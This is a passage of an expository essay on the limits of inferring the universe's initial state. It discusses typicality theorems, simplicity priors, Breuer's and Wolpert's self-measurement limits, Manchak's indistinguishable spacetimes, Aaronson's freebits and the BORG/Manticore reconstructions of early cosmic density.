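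Reimann and Nessi add a qualification for classical systems. A large-scale quantity such as the total kinetic energy of a gas is almost the same in nearly all microstates, so measuring it reveals little about which microstate the gas is in. The difference from quantum mechanics appears when observers can measure individual particles. They consider their argument physically convincing but say nobody has proved it in general.

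Physicists already knew other limits on learning quantum states. Nobody can precisely measure the wave function of a single system, and no device can reliably copy an unknown one. An observer can still rule out many candidate states. A theorem in general relativity by the philosopher JB Manchak also leaves observers able to rule out many candidates. It shows that for each spacetime of a certain class, there is another with a different overall structure that inhabitants of the first could not tell apart from their own. Manchak constructs the second spacetime by cutting and pasting, and critics object that the result is physically unreasonable. That criticism doesn't apply to Chen and Tumulka's theorem, which covers nearly all the states in the subspace rather than specially constructed ones.

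### An agent that expects a short description

The theorem is about typical states, and a wave function with a short description is not typical in the strictest sense. Barrett and colleagues, who include Chen, define a typical state as one that is not special in any way an algorithm could describe. The centre of a bell curve is atypical by this definition because it can be identified from the curve alone. Every wave function that a program can compute is atypical too. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless assume that the initial wave function is computable, and require only the particles' positions to be typical. Chen has therefore worked both from the assumption that the initial wave function is typical and from the assumption that it is computable.

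The uniform distribution gives zero probability to the set of all computable wave functions, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers and each wave function is a single point on the sphere, with no area. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so an agent with the uniform prior could never conclude that the universe began in a simple wave function, whatever it observed.

A somewhat different measure would not change this. *Canonical Typicality For Other Ensembles Than Micro-Canonical* (2023) shows that closely related results don't depend on starting from the uniform distribution, and Chen and Tumulka say their result can be extended in the same way. But a simplicity prior is much further from uniform, because it gives substantial probability to individual wave functions.

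In the earlier example of a thousand spins, the "Past Hypothesis" is that the first 500 are up. Suppose two agents examine 50 of the other spins, and all 50 are up.

The agent with a uniform prior had given this result a probability of $2^{-50}$. Its distribution over wave functions has hardly changed, because the density has shifted by less than one part in $2^{150}$ for all but a fraction $2^{-100}$ of them. It still gives the next spin a 50 percent chance of being up, and would still do so after 400 ups in a row.

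The other agent has a simplicity prior. Its hypotheses include the density matrix $\rho_0$ and the wave function in which all 1,000 spins are up. Suppose the wave function takes 20 more bits to describe, so it starts out $2^{20}$ times less probable than $\rho_0$. Observing 50 ups multiplies its relative odds by $2^{50}$, which makes it about a billion times more probable than $\rho_0$, so the agent expects the next spin to be up.

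So the theorem need not limit an agent with a simplicity prior. A more general reason is that the agent knows its candidate states in advance and can design measurements to distinguish them. There are fewer than $2^{30{,}001}$ wave functions with descriptions of up to 30,000 bits, which is negligible compared with $d_0$. If those states were nearly perpendicular to one another, a single measurement could identify the right one, and the result would fit in 4 kilobytes. But some simple states overlap heavily, such as two that differ slightly in one parameter, and no measurement can reliably distinguish those.

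The agent would succeed only if the true state was on its list. If $\Psi$ was typical, the agent would see results that looked like coin tosses and would settle on $\rho_0$, which has a short description and predicts those results as well as $\Psi$ does. The agent would be wrong about the initial state, and by the theorem no later observation would correct the error.

The two agents' priors therefore matter more than their data. I think the 50 ups example is a strong reason not to use a uniform prior to learn about an unknown world, but it doesn't show that the real initial state is simple.

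### Agents that can measure only their surroundings

Identifying a state from a list may require a measurement on the whole universe, including other branches. Real agents can measure only a small part of it, and for them a stronger theorem applies. Popescu, Short and Winter, in *The foundations of statistical mechanics from entanglement*, divide the universe into a small system and its environment. They prove that for almost every wave function of the whole, the small system's own state is nearly the same as if the universe were in the even mixture $\rho_0$. The average distance between the two is at most

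$$\frac{d_S}{\sqrt{d_0}}$$

where $d_S$ is the dimension of the small system. For ten spins out of a hundred, this is $2^{10}/2^{50}$, or about $10^{-12}$. *Canonical Typicality* established a similar result at about the same time, and traces parts of the argument to an appendix that Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1952.

Canonical typicality reverses the order of "most" and "every", so for most wave functions, every measurement on the small system gives nearly the same probabilities as $\rho_0$. Knowing the candidates in advance then no longer helps. An agent with a list of two typical wave functions could tell them apart with a measurement on the whole universe, but not with any measurement on the Earth. By the same rough count as before, the bound applies until the small system contains about half of all the particles in the universe, and the Earth has only about $10^{50}$ atoms.

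Simple states can escape this limit too, but only if they differ in ways that show up locally. "All spins up" and "all spins down" are easy to tell apart by looking at one spin. Now consider two other states of a thousand spins:

$$\frac{|\text{all up}\rangle + |\text{all down}\rangle}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|\text{all up}\rangle - |\text{all down}\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both states have very short descriptions, and they are exactly perpendicular. Someone with access to all the spins could tell the states apart by measuring each spin sideways and counting the negative results, since the count is always even for the first state and always odd for the second. But if even one spin is out of reach, every measurement on the other 999 has the same probabilities for both states. An agent with a simplicity prior would therefore have no reason to change the odds it first assigned to them.

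*Equilibration and the eigenstate thermalization hypothesis* (2025) describes a related difficulty in distinguishing the first of these states from an ordinary mixture of "all up" and "all down". The experimenter needs a joint measurement of the spins, with its direction aligned extremely precisely. Adding up separate measurements of the individual spins does not distinguish the two.

A short description can also produce a state that looks typical. A program could set the components of a wave function using the digits of π, which *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) gives as an example of a sequence that only looks random. The resulting wave function would probably look like $\rho_0$ to any agent confined to a small region. An agent that had this wave function on its list would have no local evidence for it.

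Waiting for the universe to change helps an agent tell two initial states apart only if the laws carry the difference between them to where the agent is. Cosmologists can look for some of these differences. For example, the Bunch-Davies vacuum and a state with some initial heat can leave different traces in the microwave background. But cosmologists have no such test for the small local changes to the vacuum that Wallace rejects.

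### Choosing by simplicity

Chen and Tumulka accept that evidence might lead physicists to replace the subspace $\mathcal{H}_0$, but they treat this as giving up the theory, not as learning about $\Psi$ within it. If the choice of subspace is a law, they expect it to be simple and natural, so physicists shouldn't adjust it to fit random-looking facts such as the shape of Ireland. They therefore use simplicity to choose the subspace, but a uniform distribution within it. An agent with a simplicity prior over wave functions in effect treats each candidate as a separate theory with a one-dimensional subspace. The theorem does not limit comparisons between such theories.

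Chen and Tumulka also suggest that simplicity may be a reason, though a defeasible one, to favour density matrix realism. $\rho_0$ is much simpler than any typical wave function and makes almost the same predictions, so physicists could take it to be the actual state of the universe. The two options can still differ physically. In a draft of the paper, Chen and Tumulka (2025) noted that Bohmian particles follow different paths under $\rho_0$ than under a wave function.

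The argument works only against typical wave functions. Wallace's vacuum is a simple one and, like $\rho_0$, has a short description, so simplicity alone gives little reason to prefer $\rho_0$ to it. In a 2026 talk in Stockholm, *Density Matrix Realism, Arrows of Time, and Observation Typicality*, Chen explored how the limits on observation bear on the choice between density matrices and wave functions.

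Chen and Tumulka also see a conflict with positivism, the view that a statement nobody can test is unscientific or meaningless. They think there are good reasons to regard the wave function of the universe as objective, yet observers can't measure it even roughly if it is typical. Not knowing it makes little practical difference, because the subspace almost completely determines the probabilities that a typical wave function gives to any observation.

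The account doesn't say what evidence should make physicists give up a subspace. The cutoff of $10^{-10^{31}}$ can't serve as the test, because no record people could make would be improbable enough. Chen and Tumulka also mention a threshold from the mathematician Émile Borel, who argued that an event specified in advance with a probability below about $10^{-200}$ will never happen. An agent that used Borel's threshold would have to see 665 ups in a row before it abandoned the even mixture, whereas the agent with the simplicity prior changed its mind after little more than 20. Chen and Tumulka plan to address which observations would disconfirm the theory in a companion paper, *Observation Typicality*, which they listed in 2026 as in preparation. They also plan to cover local measurements and the theorem's application to systems smaller than the universe there.

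## Observers who try to know the system they belong to

Chen and Tumulka's theorem would limit what even an observer outside the universe could know. Real observers are inside it, and some physicists and philosophers argue that this alone keeps them from knowing the whole. Their arguments mostly concern measurement, in which an observer interacts with a system until the observer's state reflects the system's. An agent can also guess a description of the universe, calculate what it would see if the guess were right, and compare that with its records.

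Measuring the state of a universe takes much more memory than guessing a short description that generates it. An observer made of 200 cells in a Rule 30 universe couldn't store a row 2,001 cells wide, but it could store the rule and the single black cell that generate the row.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

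Consider a world of three switches, each on or off, in which the observer consists of the first two. The world has eight possible states, but the observer has only four, and it has to record whatever it learns in its own two switches. Each state of the observer is therefore compatible with two states of the world.

The observer might try to get around this by copying the third switch into its first. If the copying works, those two switches agree, which leaves only four possible states of the world, one for each state of the observer. But the world also has four states in which the two switches disagree, and the observer cannot tell from its own switches whether it is in one of them, so it has to assume that the copying worked.

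Counting states isn't enough when the observer has infinitely many of them. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives a more general version of the theorem. Two states of the whole are indistinguishable to the observer if they leave the observer in the same state, and any nontrivial system has at least one such pair.

By Harlow and colleagues' estimate of human information capacity, a person who used every bit to record the microstate of the visible early universe would capture only about one part in $10^{64}$ of it.

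In quantum mechanics, the theorem implies that an observer can't measure the entanglement between itself and something outside. For example, an observer that was one of the spins couldn't distinguish the two superpositions of "all up" and "all down" described earlier, because its own spin is in the same even mixture in both.

*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts the theorem but disputes Breuer's further claim that the observer can't tell such a superposition from an ordinary mixture. It argues that the observer could examine results one run at a time instead of statistically. This doesn't seem to help, because each run would appear to have one definite result whether the state was a superposition or a mixture.

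Materov (2026) argues in *The Embedded-Observer No-Go Theorem* that an observer coupled to the rest of a closed quantum system cannot both reconstruct the state of the whole system and evolve under a fixed law of its own. Much of this seems to follow from the coupling alone, since an observer influenced by its surroundings generally has no such law.

An agent can still guess. The observer in the three-switch world could guess that all three switches are on, including its own, and it might be right. If one of its own switches was off, that would refute the guess, but the observer could never discover that the third was off. Breuer's theorem therefore limits how far an agent can check a guess. If two guesses would leave the agent in the same state, it can choose between them only by a prior preference, such as one for simplicity. The guess also doesn't need to contain a full-size description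 of the agent, because a program that generates the world also generates the agent.

### Wolpert's inference devices

Breuer's observer fails because it is smaller than the system it belongs to. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) found a limit that holds for observers of any size, with any computing power and under any laws of physics.

Let $U$ be the set of all complete histories that the laws allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$. In a history $u$, $X(u)$ is the device's setup, including the question someone puts to it, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, yes or no. Both answers must occur in some history. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be the fact in question, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that in every history with that setup,

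$$Y(u) = \text{yes} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

Wolpert proves that for every device, there is a yes-or-no fact that it does not infer. The proof is a diagonal argument, like the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be "yes" when the device answers no, and "no" when it answers yes. When the device is asked whether $\Gamma$ is "yes", it is wrong under every setup, because $\Gamma$ is always the opposite of its answer.

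Wolpert shows that a question about a computer's own answer can also be a question about the universe's future. Take all the states of a deterministic, reversible universe in which the computer's display says yes at noon, and evolve those states forward to midnight under its laws. Then ask the computer whether the actual universe at midnight will be outside the resulting set. It will be outside exactly when the display says no at noon, so the displayed answer is always wrong, even if someone typed the correct answer into the program beforehand.

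Another of Wolpert's theorems concerns two devices that people can set up independently. If the first has to predict whether the second will answer yes, and the second has to predict whether the first will answer no, they can't both be right, because their answers would have to be both the same and opposite. So the devices can't both be guaranteed to infer each other. He also limits their accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If each device has two setups, chosen independently and equally often, the product of their scores is at most 1/4. Both can score 1/2, for example, if each always answers one question about the other device correctly and guesses on its remaining question.

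Wolpert's restatement of the theory, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), stresses that the devices don't need to be able to refer to themselves. The same mathematics covers observation, prediction, memory and control.

Wolpert proves that for any one fact with at least two possible values, some device infers it, so the theorem doesn't put the initial conditions beyond the reach of every device. But his definition of inference is weak. A device asked whether the fact has a certain value counts as right if its setup makes that value impossible and it then answers no. Counting such answers makes Wolpert's impossibility results stronger, but it also means his possibility results tell us little about what a scientist could find out.

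Wolpert's theory also offers an alternative to Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of computer. He defines the inference complexity of a fact by how narrowly one has to constrain a device's setup to get correct answers. This measure also depends on the device, but a universe can contain at most one universal device, which can infer every fact under consideration and emulate every other device. Such a device would be a natural standard, but a universe might not contain one, and Wolpert concludes that a physical one would have to be infinite and could be universal at only one moment. We therefore can't use this standard in practice to settle whether the laws of physics are short.

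An agent could hold the correct laws and initial state in memory and still answer Wolpert's question wrongly, like the computer with the right answer typed in. His theorem limits which answers an agent can be sure of getting right, and a guess is never certain to be right. Wolpert says Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" about predicting the future, but Laplace did not place his demon inside the universe, and a demon outside it could answer every question about the devices inside.

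### Spacetimes that no observer could tell apart

In general relativity, no signal travels faster than light, so even a perfect observer can have information only about events in their past light cone, the region from which a signal could have reached them. The philosopher David Malament conjectured in 1977 that in almost every spacetime this information is not enough to determine the spacetime's overall shape, and Manchak proved it in 2009.

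Manchak's theorem states that for almost every spacetime $M$, there is a different spacetime $M'$ that contains an exact copy of every past light cone in $M$. $M'$ also has the same local properties, meaning those that depend only on the immediate surroundings of each point, such as obeying Einstein's equation. No observer in $M$ could ever rule out being in $M'$. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) adds that real observers can't map their whole past light cone, but allowing them to do so only makes the theorem stronger. According to *Determinism and general relativity* (2020), the exceptions include spacetimes with a point whose past is the entire spacetime, including the point itself.

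We can see how the proof works by drawing $M$ on paper with time running upwards, so that each past light cone is a triangle with its tip at the top.

1. Choose an endless list of past light cones that together cover $M$.
2. Take an endless row of copies of the sheet. The first copy will preserve the first cone on the list, the second copy the second cone, and so on.
3. Put a spare copy between each sheet and the next.
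4. Cut horizontal slits in the sheets, always outside the cone that a sheet has to preserve.
5. Glue the lower edge of each slit to the upper edge of the matching slit in the neighbouring sheet, and vice versa. Anything that moves up into a slit comes out in the next sheet.

The sheets form one connected spacetime, which philosophers call a clothesline. Every view that an observer could have in $M$ also occurs in one of the clothesline's sheets, but the clothesline as a whole differs from $M$. The ends of the slits have to be left out, so the clothesline has infinitely many holes. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) points this out and looks for extra conditions under which indistinguishable spacetimes must be the same.

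A spacetime is globally hyperbolic if it has a slice, like a single moment of time, that every possible path through spacetime crosses exactly once. Only then can the state on one slice determine the state everywhere else. In 2011 Manchak also showed that a globally hyperbolic spacetime has an indistinguishable counterpart that is not globally hyperbolic. So observers can't establish by observation alone that the universe has a complete set of initial conditions.

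Linford (2026) argues in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* that observers can't establish that the whole universe had a beginning either. He counts the universe as having a beginning only if every path into the past ends after a finite length and time has a consistent direction everywhere. Manchak had already shown that a spacetime with a consistent direction of time has an observationally indistinguishable counterpart without one. Linford adds counterparts in which some paths into the past never end, by gluing an infinitely old stretch of empty space into one of the spare sheets.

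Such surgery could violate Einstein's equation, so Linford also builds a counterpart that obeys it. He starts with an expanding universe full of dust (matter without pressure). He then uses a white hole instead of a spare sheet. This white hole is the time reverse of a star collapsing into a black hole, so a cloud of dust erupts from it into empty space. Some paths through the empty space extend back in time forever. The energy density is never negative, and the surroundings of every point look like part of a fairly ordinary universe. Linford claims only that it is hard to find a law that would exclude this universe, not that it is realistic.

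### Whether simplicity rules out the counterparts

A universe made of infinitely many copies with slits in them seems absurdly contrived, and Linford agrees that such clotheslines are implausible. But he points out that counterparts can be built in many other ways, and that although each is improbable, the chance that one of them is real may not be small.

He also doubts that induction can help. Scientists generalise from observations to laws, but most laws are local, and a spacetime and its clothesline share all their local properties. Linford compares this to predicting when a radioactive nucleus will decay. Once we know the nucleus's state and the law, more data about the past can't improve the prediction. *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) reports that the philosopher John Norton also concluded that we can't justify our preference for "reasonable" spacetimes over contrived ones.

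Cosmologists could instead assume the cosmological principle, that the universe is roughly the same everywhere on large scales. Linford suspects that this is circular, because it assumes one global property to infer others. He also cites a textbook's claim that perfectly uniform universes have zero probability on any reasonable measure. But computable wave functions also have zero probability under Chen and Tumulka's uniform distribution, and that gave an agent with a simplicity prior no reason to reject them.

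The universal prior also offers an answer to Linford's argument from the number of counterparts. Under this prior, the counterparts don't become probable just because there are infinitely many of them. Suppose that a program for a clothesline consists of a program for the original universe, 100 bits of instructions for cutting and gluing, and a code for where to cut. There are infinitely many such codes, but their weights add up to at most 1. Together, the clotheslines made this way therefore get at most $2^{-100}$ of the original universe's weight. Other ways of constructing clotheslines would add to this total, and nobody has worked out by how much.

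An agent can therefore guess that the universe is uniform and had a single beginning. It may be right, but if it is wrong, it can't expect to find out from observations. For the same reason, no data would reverse the preference of an agent whose computer was designed around clotheslines.

### Aaronson's freebits

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured a more radical limit, that it may be impossible to assign even probabilities to some details of the initial state.

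The conjecture starts from the established limit on measuring a single system's quantum state. Busch (1996) reviews the proofs in *Is the Quantum State (an) Observable?*. Suppose a photon is polarised either vertically or at 45 degrees. A vertical filter always lets the first kind through and lets the second kind through half the time. Any photon that gets through is vertical afterwards, so the measurement destroys the evidence of what it was before, and nobody can copy the photon first to allow a second try. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible measurement identifies the photon correctly only about 85 percent of the time.

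Some photons in the microwave background have travelled almost undisturbed since the early universe. Aaronson supposes that the states of some such particles go back to the initial state of the universe, and that no large-scale event since then has fixed them. He calls these particles freebits if nobody could give even the odds of their being in one state or another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. If a freebit reached a person's brain and chaotic processes there amplified its effect, even a physicist who knew the laws perfectly could not give the odds of what the person would do.

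Quantum mechanics doesn't require an unknown state to lack probabilities. An agent that knows nothing about a photon's polarisation can describe it by an even mixture, which gives a probability for every measurement. The Statistical Postulate likewise assigns probabilities to the whole initial microstate. Aaronson can object that these probabilities are assumed, not measured, but the claim that there are none is also an assumption. If someone could accurately predict the probabilities of people's choices, that would be evidence against freebits playing a part in those choices.

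An agent might be able to calculate a photon's state even if nobody can measure it. If the universe began in a simple state such as the Bunch-Davies vacuum, that state and the laws of physics would fix the probability of every result for every photon in the microwave background. An agent that guessed the initial state correctly could in principle calculate these probabilities, which Aaronson thinks may not exist. His conjecture doesn't prevent an agent from guessing a short description of the initial state, but if freebits exist, any such description is wrong or incomplete.

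## Reconstructing the early density of the universe from galaxies

Cosmologists already infer how matter was spread through our part of the universe almost 13.8 billion years ago. They guess the early distribution and check their guesses against maps of where galaxies are now.

Astronomers can't directly see how matter was distributed in our own neighbourhood at that early time. The microwave background shows the universe at roughly the right age, but only on a distant shell, now about 14,000 megaparsecs away. (A megaparsec, or Mpc, is 3.26 million light years.) The light that left our neighbourhood then has long since travelled away from us, and the matter has formed the galaxies around us.

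In this work, "initial conditions" means the density of matter when the universe was about a thousandth of its present size, a few hundred thousand years after the big bang. That is much later than the initial states that Tegmark, Chen, and Hartle and Hawking discuss.

### Guessing a start and running it forward

Cosmologists usually reduce a galaxy map to a few statistics, such as how strongly galaxies cluster at each distance. These are enough to estimate $A_s$ and $n_s$, but they discard where the galaxies are. Field-level inference keeps that information. *Field-level inference in cosmology* (Leclercq, 2025) defines it as any method that calculates the probability of a full map without first compressing the map.

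The obvious approach would be to start from today's galaxies and run the laws backwards. *ROBIN-PIP* (2026) explains why this fails. Surveys miss parts of the sky and many faint galaxies, and their measurements are noisy, so they don't determine today's state well enough for a unique calculation backwards. An algorithm called BORG (Bayesian Origin Reconstruction from Galaxies) therefore only runs time forwards:

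1. Fill a cubic grid with white noise, which means one random number per cell, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Adjust the strength of the noise at each size to match ΛCDM, which turns it into a map of early density. Then calculate how gravity moves the matter up to the present.
3. Shift the matter along the line of sight to allow for its motion. Surveys estimate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, and motion towards or away from us changes the redshift.
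4. Predict how many galaxies the survey should have found in each cell. Galaxies don't follow matter exactly, so this step uses a formula with adjustable numbers.
5. Calculate the probability of the actual counts given the prediction, and combine it with the prior probability of the white noise.
6. Calculate how a small change to each cell's number would affect the result.
7. Use these calculations to move to a new field, and repeat.

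BORG also keeps updating the adjustable numbers in the galaxy formula, because nobody knows them in advance.

The difficult part is moving to a new field. Changing every number at random and then deciding whether to keep the result is hopeless on a typical grid, which has 16.8 million cells. Almost every direction leads away from the probable fields, so changing each number by about 0.01 would typically make the field less probable by a factor of $10^{364}$, even before any comparison with galaxies.

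BORG uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead. This method treats the list of numbers as the position of a ball in a space of 16.8 million dimensions, where improbable fields are high ground. It gives the ball a random push and calculates its path from the slopes found in step 6. If the calculation conserved the ball's energy exactly, the method could accept every new position in any number of dimensions, but small numerical errors force it to reject some. Leclercq writes that this is still the only known way to sample such large problems when the model is non-linear.

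After many pushes, BORG has sampled early density fields in proportion to their probability given the observed galaxies. The result is a collection of possible initial conditions, like the many starting rows that fit one column of Rule 30, except that each has a probability.

### Manticore-Local

McAlpine, Jasche and colleagues (2025), in *The Manticore Project I*, applied an improved version of BORG to a catalogue of about 69,000 galaxies. Their grid is a cube 1,000 Mpc wide, centred on us and divided into $256^3$ cells, each 3.9 Mpc wide. The galaxies constrain it well only out to about 200 Mpc, because the catalogue contains too few galaxies farther away.

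The team ran five searches from different random starts, each taking about 750,000 processor hours, and kept 50 fields. They then ran each field forward again with a more accurate gravity program. This reconstruction, Manticore-Local, contains counterparts of fourteen known galaxy clusters, including Virgo, Coma and Perseus. According to the paper's abstract, each is within one degree of its observed position on the sky, but the detailed results give typical offsets of one to two degrees. Both figures are smaller than a grid cell, which covers three to five degrees at the clusters' distances. This precision is possible because the matter in a cluster came from a region many cells wide.

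Finding the clusters in the right places is a weak test, because their galaxies were in the catalogue. A better test is to compare the reconstruction with measurements of how galaxies move, which BORG did not use. McAlpine and colleagues compared several reconstructions with five sets of such measurements, and Manticore-Local fitted all five best.

However, fifty fields are a small sample of the possibilities. The team checked whether the five searches had reached the same range of fields by comparing the variation between searches with the variation within each one. The ratio was 1.06 for the overall fit to the galaxies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Leclercq recommends aiming for about 1.01 for every inferred quantity, and warns that a search can look finished by some measures while the field is still far from settled. The collection has since grown, and *Caustic Skeleton and the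 Local Cosmic Web* (2026) uses three fields from a set of eighty to study the region around the Coma cluster.

### Three million bits for our neighbourhood

The sphere that the galaxies constrain contains

$$\frac{\tfrac{4}{3}\pi (200\text{ Mpc})^3}{(3.9\text{ Mpc})^3} \approx 560{,}000 \text{ cells.}$$

A short program can state the statistics of the white noise in these cells, since it only has to specify a bell curve and say that the numbers are independent. It takes a few more bits to turn the noise into density using ΛCDM. But the particular numbers for our own neighbourhood take far more. Recording one number from this bell curve to the nearest 0.1 requires an average of

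$$\log_2\frac{\sqrt{2\pi e}}{0.1} \approx 5.4 \text{ bits,}$$

so the whole sphere takes about 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. That is a hundred times longer than the 30,000 bits allowed earlier for a program containing the laws of physics. Each further decimal digit adds almost 2 million bits.

This count assumes that the numbers are independent. If a short pseudorandom generator had produced them, the field would have a short description that nobody could find. Manticore-Local can't settle this, because its prior favours fields that look random. In early runs with a weaker prior, the inferred fields had slight patterns that ΛCDM doesn't predict, so McAlpine and colleagues added terms that penalise such patterns. The resulting fields were consistent with white noise, but this mostly shows that the penalties worked. The microwave background is better evidence that the early fluctuations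 were close to random.

On the many-worlds view, the 3 million bits are information about which branch the observer is in, because every such field occurs in some branch. An observer can therefore learn them without contradicting Chen and Tumulka's theorem, which limits only what observations can reveal about the initial wave function.

### What the galaxies determine

The catalogue can't supply all 3 million bits. Even if all 69,000 galaxies were inside the sphere, listing the number in each cell would take at most about 310,000 bits. BORG also sorts the galaxies into 32 classes by brightness and distance, which adds at most 5 bits per galaxy, or 345,000 bits. The total is at most a little over one bit per cell, and 5.4 are needed. Some of those bits also reflect chance events in galaxy formation rather than the early density. So most of the digits in any one reconstructed field must come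 from the prior.

A simpler problem that Leclercq discusses shows how the prior and the data combine. Suppose a cell's true number comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement adds noise of variance $N$. If the measurement reads $d$, the best estimate and its remaining variance are

$$\frac{d}{1+N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N}{1+N}$$

With $N=1$ and a reading of 2, the best estimate is 1, halfway between the reading and the prior mean of 0. The measurement supplies half a bit of information about the cell. The same formulas apply to regions with no survey data, where $N$ is infinite, so the estimate is 0 and the variance stays at 1.

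Each field that BORG produces contains plausible clusters and empty regions everywhere, even behind the dust of the Milky Way, where the catalogue has few galaxies. Comparing the fields shows which features to trust. All 50 simulations of the Coma cluster have a similar core and similar large filaments of matter leading into it, but the fine detail around them differs. Features that appear in only one simulation come mainly from the prior.

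The simulations also need finer detail than BORG infers. They follow $1024^3$ particles, 64 for each cell, and a separate program generates the small-scale pattern at random.

| Part of the starting field | How many numbers | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Cells within 200 Mpc | 560,000 | Galaxies and the prior |
| Other cells in the cube | 16 million | The prior |
| Detail smaller than a cell | 1.06 billion | Random draws |

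An average cell has the mass of 2.4 trillion suns, more than the entire Milky Way, so Manticore-Local can't show how a galaxy like ours began. It also uses no galaxies closer than about 10 Mpc, because the team excluded the ones that look brightest.

### Manticore-Deep and two independent checks

*The Manticore Project II* (McAlpine, Jasche and colleagues, June 2026) extended the method to a much larger volume. Manticore-Deep combines five surveys containing 1,664,630 galaxies in total. Its volume is a cube $4\,h^{-1}$ gigaparsecs wide, where $h$ is the expansion rate of the universe in units of 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec. With the team's value of $h = 0.681$, the width is about 6,000 Mpc, or 20 billion light years.

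No computer available to them could handle the whole cube at once, so they divided it into 64 smaller cubes and treated each separately. Only 27 of these contain galaxies from the surveys, and random fields fill the rest. Neighbouring cubes share some galaxies near their edges, which helps structures continue smoothly from one cube to the next. The calculation took about 30 million processor hours and produced 15 fields for the whole volume.

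BORG adjusts the expected number of galaxies separately in each small cube, so a cube with more matter than average is hard to distinguish from one with more galaxies for the same amount of matter. Patterns wider than a small cube therefore come mostly from the prior. The data are also sparser than in Manticore-Local, with only about one galaxy per 180 cells in the small cubes that contain galaxies.

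The team tested the result against two effects on the microwave background that they hadn't used in the reconstruction. One is gravitational lensing, in which matter bends the background's light on its way to us. The Planck satellite's data provide a map of the total effect in each direction. The team calculated the map that their reconstructed matter should produce, and it matched Planck's map better than simulations of random universes did, by 7.4 standard deviations. When the team smoothed over small holes in the survey's coverage, the figure rose to 11.2. Most lensing comes from matter farther away than these surveys reach, so even a perfect reconstruction of the surveyed volume would reproduce only part of Planck's map.

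The other test checks the velocities that Manticore-Deep assigns to galaxy clusters. Hot gas in a cluster scatters the microwave background, making it look slightly warmer in that direction if the cluster is moving towards us and slightly cooler if it is moving away. This is called the kinetic Sunyaev-Zel'dovich effect. It is too weak to see in a single cluster with Planck's data, so the team combined 64,750 groups and clusters, weighting each by its Manticore-Deep velocity. Wrong velocities would make the warm and cool signals cancel. The team detected the effect at a median of 3.5 standard deviations across the 15 fields, with most between 2.9 and 4.3. The signal disappeared when they shuffled the velocities among the clusters.

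These results are good evidence that Manticore-Deep describes the real universe and not just one with similar statistics. But both tests average over a huge volume, so they can't show that any particular cell is right. They also test today's matter and its motion, so they support the reconstructed early field only insofar as today's matter depends on it. That dependence is weakest where gravity has changed the matter most.

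### What gravity hides

Gravity erases much of the visible evidence of where matter came from. The Perseus cluster has a mass of about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ suns, as much as 500 average cells. A cluster is at least 200 times as dense as the critical density, a standard reference value about three times the average density of matter, so the matter from those 500 cells now fills less than the volume of one. Streams of matter from different directions have passed through one another many times, so a galaxy's present position inside the cluster reveals little about which cell it came from.

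The laws of gravity preserve the information, so someone who knew the exact position and velocity of every particle could run the laws backwards, just as a complete later row of Rule 30 identifies the start row. But surveys don't observe dark matter directly, and they measure a galaxy's motion only along the line of sight. Small errors also grow quickly in a backwards calculation. Many different arrangements of those 500 cells would produce a cluster that looks the same to us. Matter that has not collapsed is easier to trace, since gravity has moved it less and in a more orderly way.

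Knowing more of the final state helps a great deal. The Oskar Klein Centre's *Leveraging AI to create a digital twin of the Universe* describes a neural network that learns to correct a guess at the initial conditions. Researchers trained it on 6,000 simulations, then used it to reconstruct one simulation's input from its output. A new simulation run from the reconstructed input closely matched the original. But this test did not use a catalogue of galaxies, and the researchers had not yet applied the method to the real sky.

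Researchers also know the true initial conditions of a simulated universe, unlike those of the real one, so they can check inferences against them. *Learning the Universe* (2026) uses a simulated universe to test faster neural methods for inferring initial conditions, with BORG's approach as the benchmark.

### When the assumed laws are wrong

Both Manticore reconstructions assume ΛCDM with fixed parameters. If an assumed law is slightly wrong, BORG may still fit the galaxies by changing the initial conditions it infers, which will then be wrong too. This happened with an earlier reconstruction, which gave some clusters two to three times their observed masses and contained so many massive clusters that it seemed to conflict with ΛCDM. The cause was the approximate method BORG used to calculate gravity. BORG had inferred initial conditions that compensated for this method's errors, so a more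 accurate simulation run from them produced clusters that were too massive.

The distance to the Coma cluster shows how an assumption can affect a result. Direct measurements put the cluster about 98 Mpc away, but ΛCDM combined with data from the early universe implies about 112 Mpc. Manticore-Local gives 106 Mpc, but McAlpine and colleagues point out that they fixed the expansion rate in advance, which keeps the inferred distance close to the one implied by the cluster's redshift. Their value is therefore not independent support for a compromise. Their result still suggests that Coma's own motion can't explain the disagreement if ΛCDM is right.

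Claims about unusual structures need the same caution. Some astronomers think we live in a huge region with much less matter than average, which would be very unlikely under ΛCDM. In Manticore-Local, the density within 200 Mpc is only about 5 percent below average. But the model forces the whole cube to have the average density, and the proposed region extends beyond the part that galaxies constrain well. All 15 fields of Manticore-Deep contain the BOSS Great Wall, a group of superclusters about 400 Mpc across that some researchers thought too large for ΛCDM. This shows that the wall can form under ΛCDM, but it doesn't show how often that would happen, because BORG searched for initial conditions that would produce the galaxies we see.

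An agent using this method therefore can't treat the laws and the initial conditions as separate problems. It could compare laws by how well each explains the galaxies, averaged over all possible initial conditions and weighted by their prior probability. A law that explains the galaxies only from very improbable initial conditions would do badly. Leclercq describes methods that infer a model's parameters together with the density field, which is a step in this direction.

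### Inflation as a barrier

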